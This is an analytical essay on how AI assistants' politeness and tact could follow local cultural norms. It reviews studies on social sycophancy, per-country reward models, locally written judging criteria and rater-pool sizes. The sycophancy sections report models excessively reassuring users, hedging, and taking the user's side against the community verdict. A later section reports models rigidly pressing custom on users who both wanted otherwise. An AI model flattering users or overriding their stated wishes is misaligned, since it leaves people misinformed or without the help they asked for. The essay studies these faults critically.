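### A shared duty of respect

These accounts suggest a middle position between one set of manners for everyone and no common standard at all:

1. Everyone deserves respect, wherever they live.
2. Respecting people includes showing it in a way they can recognise.
3. What people recognise as respect depends partly on local convention.
4. So the same duty requires different words in different places.

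The first two premises are moral claims, which no survey of raters could establish. The third is empirical, and the Japanese endings *da* and *desu* are good evidence for it. A developer who accepts the argument could ask raters everywhere whether an answer is respectful, and expect the wording of a respectful answer to vary.

Buss quotes a similar principle from Judith Martin, who writes about etiquette as Miss Manners. Martin advises us to address people as they wish to be addressed, and to tolerate standards of courtesy that differ from our own. Buss says this is probably the only universal principle of good manners. If we apply it to an assistant, the user's expectations matter more than the rater's.

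However, convention can't make every practice respectful. Buss describes a caste code in India under which Brahmins ritually humiliated people they considered untouchable, who could not say "I" to a Brahmin and had to refer to themselves with phrases such as "your humble dog". Buss considers this code bad manners as well as unjust, because following it meant telling some people that they had no dignity. An assistant that reproduced it would follow local custom but fail to show respect.

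Buss thinks students can defer to teachers, and employees to employers, if the higher-ranking person also has ways to show them respect. A Korean employee's deferential email to a director therefore seems acceptable. The middle position allows more deference in Korea than in Britain without allowing contempt for junior staff in either country.

Customs that depend on sex are harder to judge. Buss discusses a code that requires men, and only men, to hold doors open for women. Some critics think the gesture implies that women are inferior, and so fails to show respect. Defenders reply that it does show respect, even if the code reflects and reinforces unfair treatment of women, which we can condemn on other grounds. Both sides agree that women deserve respect, so the middle position does not settle the dispute. Asking the community doesn't settle it either, because its members disagree.

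*Two Types of Civility* points out that a person in this situation may have to choose between doing what seems right, which causes upset, and conforming to keep things pleasant. An assistant can sometimes avoid the choice. If a visitor asks about the custom, the assistant can describe it and mention that people disagree. In a scene set on a crowded bus, it can have a character offer a seat to whoever looks tired. But this isn't neutral, since someone who values the old custom may feel that the assistant has dropped it.

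### When politeness leaves someone uninformed

Ritual offers and jokes that a speaker can take back need not conflict with honesty, because people who know the custom don't end up with a false belief. The Iranian passenger knows that the ride isn't free, and Trobriand listeners know that a casual remark may not be serious.

A softened medical warning is different because the user may miss its urgency. Suppose a user describes chest pain spreading down one arm, and the assistant replies, "It might be worth mentioning this to a doctor at some point." Someone used to understatement, as Zinacantecs are, may realise that this is urgent, but only if they know that the assistant understates things too. A user who expects a computer to be literal may go to bed instead of getting help. The word "might" makes this worse because it can express either politeness or real doubt about the danger.

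"This could be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now" is the better answer in any community. The reason to prefer it is the user's interest in staying alive, so preferring it doesn't impose a Western taste for frankness on everyone. Buss accepts that we may have to be rude to save a life. The assistant hardly needs to be rude here, since a warning in Japanese can use polite verb endings and still tell the user to call an ambulance.

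The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to a mistake in a tax return. Local manners can shape the wording as long as the user still learns what is wrong. Some people may prefer not to know everything, such as the likely course of their illness. An assistant can respect this by asking first, but it should not guess their wishes from their nationality.

### How much protection of face is too much?

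Brown and Levinson hold that politeness protects another person's face. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) treat excessive preservation of a user's face as a fault, which they call social sycophancy, and introduce a test for it called ELEPHANT. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, explains that concern for positive face can lead a model to give undeserved praise, while concern for negative face can stop it from correcting a user who is wrong.

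Cheng and colleagues gave eight language models 3,027 requests for personal advice, then compared the replies with replies written by people. They used GPT-4o to label whether each reply showed any of four behaviours, and its labels mostly matched those of human annotators. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared.

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user emotionally | 76% | 22% |
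| Uses hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping, not changes to the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

The models also judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one post, the writer had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The top reply said the writer was in the wrong, but GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up. Across 2,000 posts where the top reply blamed the writer, the models took the writer's side 42 per cent of the time on average.

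These models are now old, but developers still have to decide how much hedging is excessive. Cheng and colleagues used English-language advice as the baseline, though they said they did not regard the human answers as the truth. If that baseline had come from a community where people hedged 80 per cent of their advice, the models' 87 per cent would look almost normal. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only English and that critics consider the theory of face ethnocentric. They also note that people are more likely to take polite advice, so some of the hedging may be useful.

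The baseline matters more for how the model words a reply than for what the reply recommends. If someone asks how to become more fearless after nearly being hit by a car, a reply that only offers tips on courage may be dangerous, however people in that country usually phrase advice. But even for judging what a reply recommends, a developer needs a better authority than a single forum. Cheng and colleagues report that some critics find the forum's users too harsh, while earlier research found that they clear people of blame disproportionately often.

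*FIGS* (2026) objects that ELEPHANT counts warmth as sycophancy. To test this, the researchers wrote cold replies designed to avoid emotional reassurance, indirect language and acceptance of the user's framing. These passed both ELEPHANT and the paper's own sycophancy test, but most failed a separate test of whether a reply acknowledged the user's feelings appropriately. A model trained only to score well on ELEPHANT could therefore become curt without giving better advice. A better question is whether kindness has changed or hidden the conclusion the user needs, although people may still disagree about how much kindness is appropriate.

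### Do people want politeness from a machine?

Users might want plain answers from an assistant even if they expect tact from their neighbours, because an assistant is not a member of anyone's community. It has no prestige to protect, and a user who accepts its help owes it nothing in return.

This objection works well against copying customs that depend on the speaker's position, such as the Malagasy habit of withholding news, but less well against customs that protect the listener. An insult can still hurt someone who knows a computer wrote it. The company that decides how the assistant speaks owes its users respect, even if the assistant does not. When a user asks for help with a letter to a colleague, the usual customs apply in full because the letter is the user's.

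People seem to carry some manners over to computers. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney had people work with a computer and then evaluate its performance. People gave kinder evaluations when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on a different computer or a paper questionnaire. This shows that people can be polite to a machine, but not how polite they want the machine to be.

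The preference data that Cheng and colleagues examined are more useful for that. They compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice, about two-thirds of them from PRISM. The preferred replies contained more emotional reassurance and more indirect language, but were no more likely to suggest only ways of coping or to accept the user's assumptions. This counts against the idea that users just want machines to be blunt, although the preferred replies may also have been better in other ways. The data don't show whether communities differ in what they want.

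Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people felt more comfortable telling sensitive things to a language model than to another person. They suggest this may be because a model doesn't threaten face as a person might. If so, some users may mind bluntness less from a chatbot, since no one they know is judging them. But others may have chosen the chatbot because it is gentle.

What users want also depends on what they are doing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* looks for ideal norms for conversations between people and AI systems, and explores how they apply in different domains. Because these norms are ideals, reporting what people usually do isn't enough to justify them. The approach also explains why someone might want a plain answer about a drug dose, a tactful draft of a condolence letter, and a lying villain for a story from the same assistant.

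A developer could therefore find more agreement on norms between countries within one domain than between domains within one country. A Korean and a British pharmacist may want much the same answer about a dose but disagree about how to write to their managers. But people don't always agree on which domain a conversation belongs to. Someone who shares a poem with an assistant may want a critic's judgement or a friend's encouragement, and communities may differ in which they assume when the user doesn't say.

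## What could be used in place of a single standard?

Researchers have tried several ways to use local judgement in place of a universal rating standard. Some collect ratings from local speakers or train a reward model for each country. Others have an AI judge write local criteria before it evaluates answers, or reward answers that match a country's survey responses. A developer could also judge answers by what each user asks for rather than by community norms.

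### Ratings from native speakers

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions, most about Chinese, Arab or Japanese culture. Many came from existing datasets, but these had few questions about social norms, so native speakers studying abroad read online posts about culture shock and wrote 646 more. Nine language models answered each question, and native speakers scored the answers from 1 to 10 for how culturally appropriate they were.

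The researchers then trained four small models from 2024 by direct preference optimisation, using the best and worst answers to each question. GPT-4o scored the models' answers out of 10 against a human reference answer. The table shows the scores before and after training.

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Gemma2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
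| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

A small set of ratings from native speakers can improve a model more than a large set of general ones. Gemma's Japanese score fell to 5.06 after training on 12,900 general preference pairs translated from English, but rose to 5.28 after training on native speakers' ratings on 757 questions.

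Ratings help much less when a model knows little about a culture to begin with. A version of Llama that other developers had trained further on Japanese text scored 5.69 in Japanese, compared with 2.63 for the original. Native ratings raised the score only from 5.69 to 6.01. Communities with little text online may therefore gain least from supplying ratings.

The dataset's main weakness for questions of tact is that it mostly tests knowledge. Native speakers immediately knew the answer to 96 per cent of the Chinese questions about social norms, 100 per cent of the Arabic ones and 87 per cent of the Japanese ones. The original raters also agreed closely with a second group, with correlations of about 0.9, whereas judges who compared the politeness of translations barely agreed. Judging how bluntly to correct a stranger is probably more like the translation task, so the two Chinese and two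 Arab raters Guo and colleagues started with would be too few to settle it.

### A reward model for each country

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, trained on the ratings in PRISM. Each started from a "global" reward model that had already learned general preferences. Ordinary fine-tuning continues training that model on all of one country's preference pairs. The paper's method, SCPO, adds a filter and a weight.

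The filter removes pairs that would add little new information. For each pair, the global model estimates the probability, p, that a rater would choose the answer the local rater chose. The filter keeps the pair only if p is below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it keeps only the pairs for which the global model predicts the opposite choice. The tuned version of the method uses 0.7, which also keeps pairs for which the global model weakly predicts the local rater's choice.

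The weight then reduces the influence of the largest disagreements:

weight = the smaller of 1 and e^((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β)

Here r is the global model's score, and β sets how quickly the weight falls as disagreement grows. When β is 1, the weight equals p / (1 − p), capped at 1.

| Global model's probability for the local choice | Kept at a threshold of 0.5? | Kept at 0.7? | Weight if kept |
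|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | No | No | – |
| 0.6 | No | Yes | 1 |
| 0.4 | Yes | Yes | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | Yes | Yes | 0.05 |

The next table shows how often each reward model picked the answer that local raters preferred, averaged over the seven countries. Contested pairs are those where local raters preferred a different answer from the one the global model picked. The last column can be approximately calculated from the other two.

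| Method | All pairs | Contested pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model | 58.6% | 0% (by definition) | 100% (by definition) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.1% | 27.4% | 87% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 35% |
| Weight only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 92% |
| Filter and weight | 62.7% | 40.6% | 78% |
| Filter and weight, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 88% |

The tuned method has the best overall accuracy, but it is only 1.3 points better than ordinary fine-tuning and hardly better on contested pairs. The untuned version is 0.7 points less accurate overall but 12 points more accurate on contested pairs, so a developer who wants a reward model that reflects local differences might reasonably prefer it. The filter without the weight does best on contested pairs, but it causes the reward model to lose much of what it had learned about the preferences local raters share with everyone else.

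### Are the largest disagreements noise?

Oh and colleagues give less weight to large disagreements because these may come from careless raters or extreme opinions. Some of their examples support this, including a reply about how many slices a cheesecake gives that ends in computer code.

Other examples suggest that the weight can discard good evidence. A Canadian user asked whether they were too old to start learning Japanese. One reply answered the question, while the other began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", as if the user were still talking. The rater preferred the first, but the global model scored the second 6.25 points higher. With β at 1, the pair's weight is about 0.002. Wanting an answer isn't specific to Canadians, so the disagreement came from an error in the global model and not from a cultural difference.

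The weight also ignores how strongly the local rater felt, so a slight preference can count for more than a strong one. A South African participant who asked how many countries use the death penalty gave 85 out of 100 to a reply that answered directly with a number and 30 to one that began by saying a precise number was difficult to give. That pair has a weight of about 0.34. A Chilean participant gave 94 and 93 to two replies about cheating in exams, and that pair has a weight of 0.5.

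If a community's idea of a good answer differs from the majority's, the global model will be most confidently wrong about the pairs that show the difference. The weighting would then reduce the influence of those pairs as if they were mistakes. Developers could check for this by showing the most contested pairs to other people from the same country. If they make the same choices, those choices probably reflect a local norm rather than carelessness. New Zealand's reward model did best when large disagreements kept most of their influence, which is a small sign that some of them were informative.

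Even the modest overall gain may not hold for larger models. With a larger global model, the three approaches were almost level: 62.6 per cent for the global model, 62.9 for ordinary fine-tuning and 63.0 for the best version of the new method. The samples were also small. Oh and colleagues included only countries with more than 20 participants and kept 15 per cent of each country's participants for testing, so the result for a country just above the minimum would rest on three or four people. All the conversations were in English, including those from Chile and Mexico.

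### Putting local standards into words

An AI judge can also write criteria for a good answer in a particular culture before choosing between two answers. Zhang and colleagues, who built the CARB benchmark, trained judges to do this with a method called Think-as-Locals. They gave the judge a reward of +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, plus a further reward if the written criteria made the correct choice more probable than it would have been without them.

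On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, training raised the score of a judge with 7 billion parameters from 62.6 to 78.8 per cent. Judges with 14 and 32 billion parameters rose from 63.6 to 82.1 per cent and from 71.4 to 84.3 per cent. All three did better than Qwen3-235B, a far larger model without this training. But most of the gain probably came from the training data. When the researchers retrained a rival 7-billion-parameter judge with a comparable set-up, it rose from 54.6 to 75.5 per cent, about three points below their own judge of that size.

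People can read and correct written criteria, which is much harder with a single score. If a judge wrote that Japanese users always want formal language, a Japanese reviewer could point out that teenagers chatting do not. But the training rewards criteria that lead to the recorded choice, whether or not they are true of the community. A crude generalisation that usually leads to that choice would earn nearly as much reward as an accurate description.

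In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) took their criteria from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, work and family. They chose 62 questions whose most common answer differed between countries, and turned each country's most common answer into a statement of that country's norms. A language model then answered training questions, and GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the relevant statements. An answer earned +1 if it supported a statement, −1 if it contradicted any of them, and 0 if it was evasive or unrelated.

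Training one small model on nine countries with survey-based rewards raised the average similarity between its survey answers and those of real respondents from 72.5 to 82.8 out of 100, compared with 79.5 for ordinary training on example answers. The test favours the reward method because the rewards come from the same survey. The rewards were also sometimes wrong, as GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels 81 per cent of the time on 101 Chinese examples.

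The method's most serious weakness is that it treats the most common answer as everyone's. One user asked whether people who have cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The Iraqi version of the model gave the answer yes, because family is very important in Iraqi culture. The answer from the example-trained model it was compared with mentioned that the user might feel conflicted. Zhao and colleagues count the firmer answer as the better one, but someone who has left an abusive family might disagree. The reward is also the same whether 55 or 95 per cent of a country holds a view.

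Survey answers also provide little information about the tact people prefer. For example, we can't infer how respondents like to be corrected from their belief that work should come before leisure.

### Following what the user asks for

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models and AI judges can follow a description of an individual user. Its 288 user profiles combine 18 sets of values, taken from World Values Survey respondents, with 16 styles. Each style is long or short, easy or difficult to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold. These traits are close to the norms that raters disagree about. For each profile, a judge had to choose which of two replies the user would prefer.

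The best judge chose correctly 42 per cent of the time with no profile and about 75 per cent with the full profile, which included about 200 statements of the user's values. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99 per cent. That last figure is partly a result of the test's design, since the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 got entirely right under that condition. Even so, the judges evidently had trouble finding the few relevant statements in the full profile. A short request such as "correct me bluntly" may therefore be more useful to a reward model than a long profile of the user.

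The judges also favored style over values when the two conflicted. Without instructions about which to prioritize, all six chose the reply that matched the user's preferred style more often than the one that matched the user's values, by an average of 33 percentage points. Without a profile, most preferred long, formal and difficult replies, so users who never state a preference may get that style by default.

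The profiles and replies were synthetic, and the profile determined the right answer by definition. Real people are less consistent. Someone may ask for harsh criticism of a poem and then be hurt by it. Profiles also raise privacy and consent questions, as Ghate and colleagues acknowledge, but most people would probably object much less to a company knowing that they like short answers than to it keeping 200 statements about their religion and politics.

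### When custom and the user disagree

Most of these methods treat a country as if it had one set of norms, although raters from the same country often disagree. An assistant that relies on nationality will therefore stereotype many users, even if it has learned their country's average perfectly.

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, studied what happens when a person's wishes conflict with a custom. For example, a user who values honesty might ask whether to correct a co-worker in public, in a place where people expect indirect feedback. The researchers asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in such situations and what most people in their country would consider appropriate.

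People mostly chose the custom. They chose the personal preference for themselves in 42 per cent of cases in Brazil, 34 per cent in South Africa, and 23 or 24 per cent in the other three countries. They agreed least when the scene was set in their own country. This may be because people know how much variation a familiar custom allows but have only a simple picture of foreign ones.

Language models often left little room for personal preference. In the main comparison, six models allowed for it in under 1 per cent to about 37 per cent of cases. These results depended heavily on the set-up. In a separate test of the prompts, Llama allowed for it in 74 to 78 per cent of cases. People also tend to follow custom, so a low figure is not in itself a fault.

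When both people in a scene wanted to ignore the custom, larger models still told them to follow it about three-quarters of the time, which is a clearer sign of rigidity. If a host and a guest would both rather keep their shoes on, it is hard to see whom the custom protects, unless someone else in the house minds.

The models also allowed more personal choice in scenes set in Western and Latin American countries than in scenes set in much of Asia and the Middle East. The scenes involved different customs, so some of this difference may be justified. But a user in Pakistan could receive more conventional advice than one in Australia just because of how a model represents the two countries.

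Telling a model more about the person did not reliably help. When Borah and colleagues asked models to answer as someone of a participant's country, age and gender, two of the six came noticeably closer to people's actual rates of following custom, while DeepSeek moved further away. The models were also poor at identifying which situations divided people, and the best correlation with human disagreement was 0.24.

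The study has limits. GPT-4o wrote the personal preferences, and all the scenes were in English. Every question had only two possible answers, which excluded other things a real guest could do, such as asking the host about the shoes.

### What can an assistant learn about a user?

An assistant can infer a user's norms from the language of the prompt, the user's country, the user's stated wishes, or the conversation so far, but each of these cues can be misleading.

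| Cue | What it can show | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Which forms of address the grammar requires, and sometimes which customs apply | Treating Mexican and Chilean users alike, or a Korean who writes in English as an American |
| Country | The most common local norm | Mistaking the average for the person, or a traveller for a resident |
| Stated wishes | What this user wants, in the user's own words | Applying an old or general request where it doesn't fit |
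| Conversation so far | The user's tone, task and reactions | Reading haste as a taste for bluntness, or textbook English as a taste for formality |

This example uses invented figures to show how the cues could be combined. Suppose people who like direct answers are twice as likely as others to write bluntly and 19 times as likely to ask for directness. We would then multiply the odds that a user likes directness by 2 if the user writes bluntly and by 19 if the user asks for directness.

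| What the assistant knows | Country where 60% like directness | Country where 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 60% | 30% |
| Country, and the user writes bluntly | 75% | 46% |
| Country, and the user asks for directness | 97% | 89% |

A user's country makes a large difference before the user has written anything, but very little after a clear request. An assistant that still softened its corrections because of the user's nationality would then be wrong about nine times in ten, even in the second country. Country and language are most useful as the basis for a first guess that the assistant readily drops.

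An assistant can also tell from the conversation who the answer is for. It can write plainly to a user who likes bluntness and still draft a deferential email to that user's Korean director.

### Which criteria could stay common?

A developer could keep one standard for some criteria and use local judgement for others. This fits the argument that everyone has a duty to show respect, but people show it in different ways.

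| Criterion | Standard | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Common | Anyone able to check the facts, including local people for facts about local customs |
| Safety-critical information | Common: the user must understand the danger | Experts for the content, local readers for whether the wording is clear |
| Directness of corrections | Local, as long as the user learns what is wrong | Local raters, then the user |
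| Length and extra detail | Local, depending on the task | Local raters, then the user |
| Formality and forms of address | Local | Native speakers, then the user |
| Whether to follow a custom | The user's decision, within common limits on harm | Local people can explain the likely consequences |

A single standard can still require different groups of raters. A question about Chinese funeral customs has the same right answer for everyone, but a rater in Canada may not know it. Local readers also have to check safety warnings, because a phrase that sounds urgent in one language may sound routine in another. A developer could ask these readers what they would do next, rather than whether the warning is polite, and count the warning as a failure if many of them wouldn't act on it.

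If a developer adds up the scores for different criteria, a courteous answer can beat a safer one. Suppose two answers to a question about chest pain receive scores out of 10 for safety and courtesy. A blunt warning gets 10 for safety and 4 for courtesy, while a gentle hint gets 5 and 10. The hint wins by 15 to 14. A safer method is to reject any answer that scores below, say, 8 for safety, and use local preferences only to choose among the rest.

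### The cost of small rater pools

Local judgement needs more raters than most of these studies had. If 60 per cent of a community prefers direct corrections, a majority of five randomly chosen members will still favour the softened style 32 per cent of the time. That risk falls to 15 per cent with 25 raters and about 2 per cent with 101.

A hundred raters working five hours each at $10 an hour would cost $5,000, or $250,000 for 50 communities, which is little for a large laboratory. Finding a hundred suitable speakers of a small language is harder than paying them, as is avoiding hiring only the young, urban and educated. The number of raters needed also multiplies if the developer wants separate results for men and women, or for medical questions and letters to an employer.

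When a pool is small, statisticians often blend the local result with the overall one, giving the local result more weight as the number of raters grows. Suppose 80 per cent of local raters prefer directness, compared with 50 per cent of raters everywhere. One common formula gives the local figure a weight of n / (n + k), where n is the number of local raters and k is a number the statistician chooses. If k is 20, five local raters would move the estimate only from 50 to 56 per cent, while 100 would move it to 75 per cent. This protects users from the quirks of five people, but it also pulls small communities towards the majority, most strongly those with the most unusual norms.
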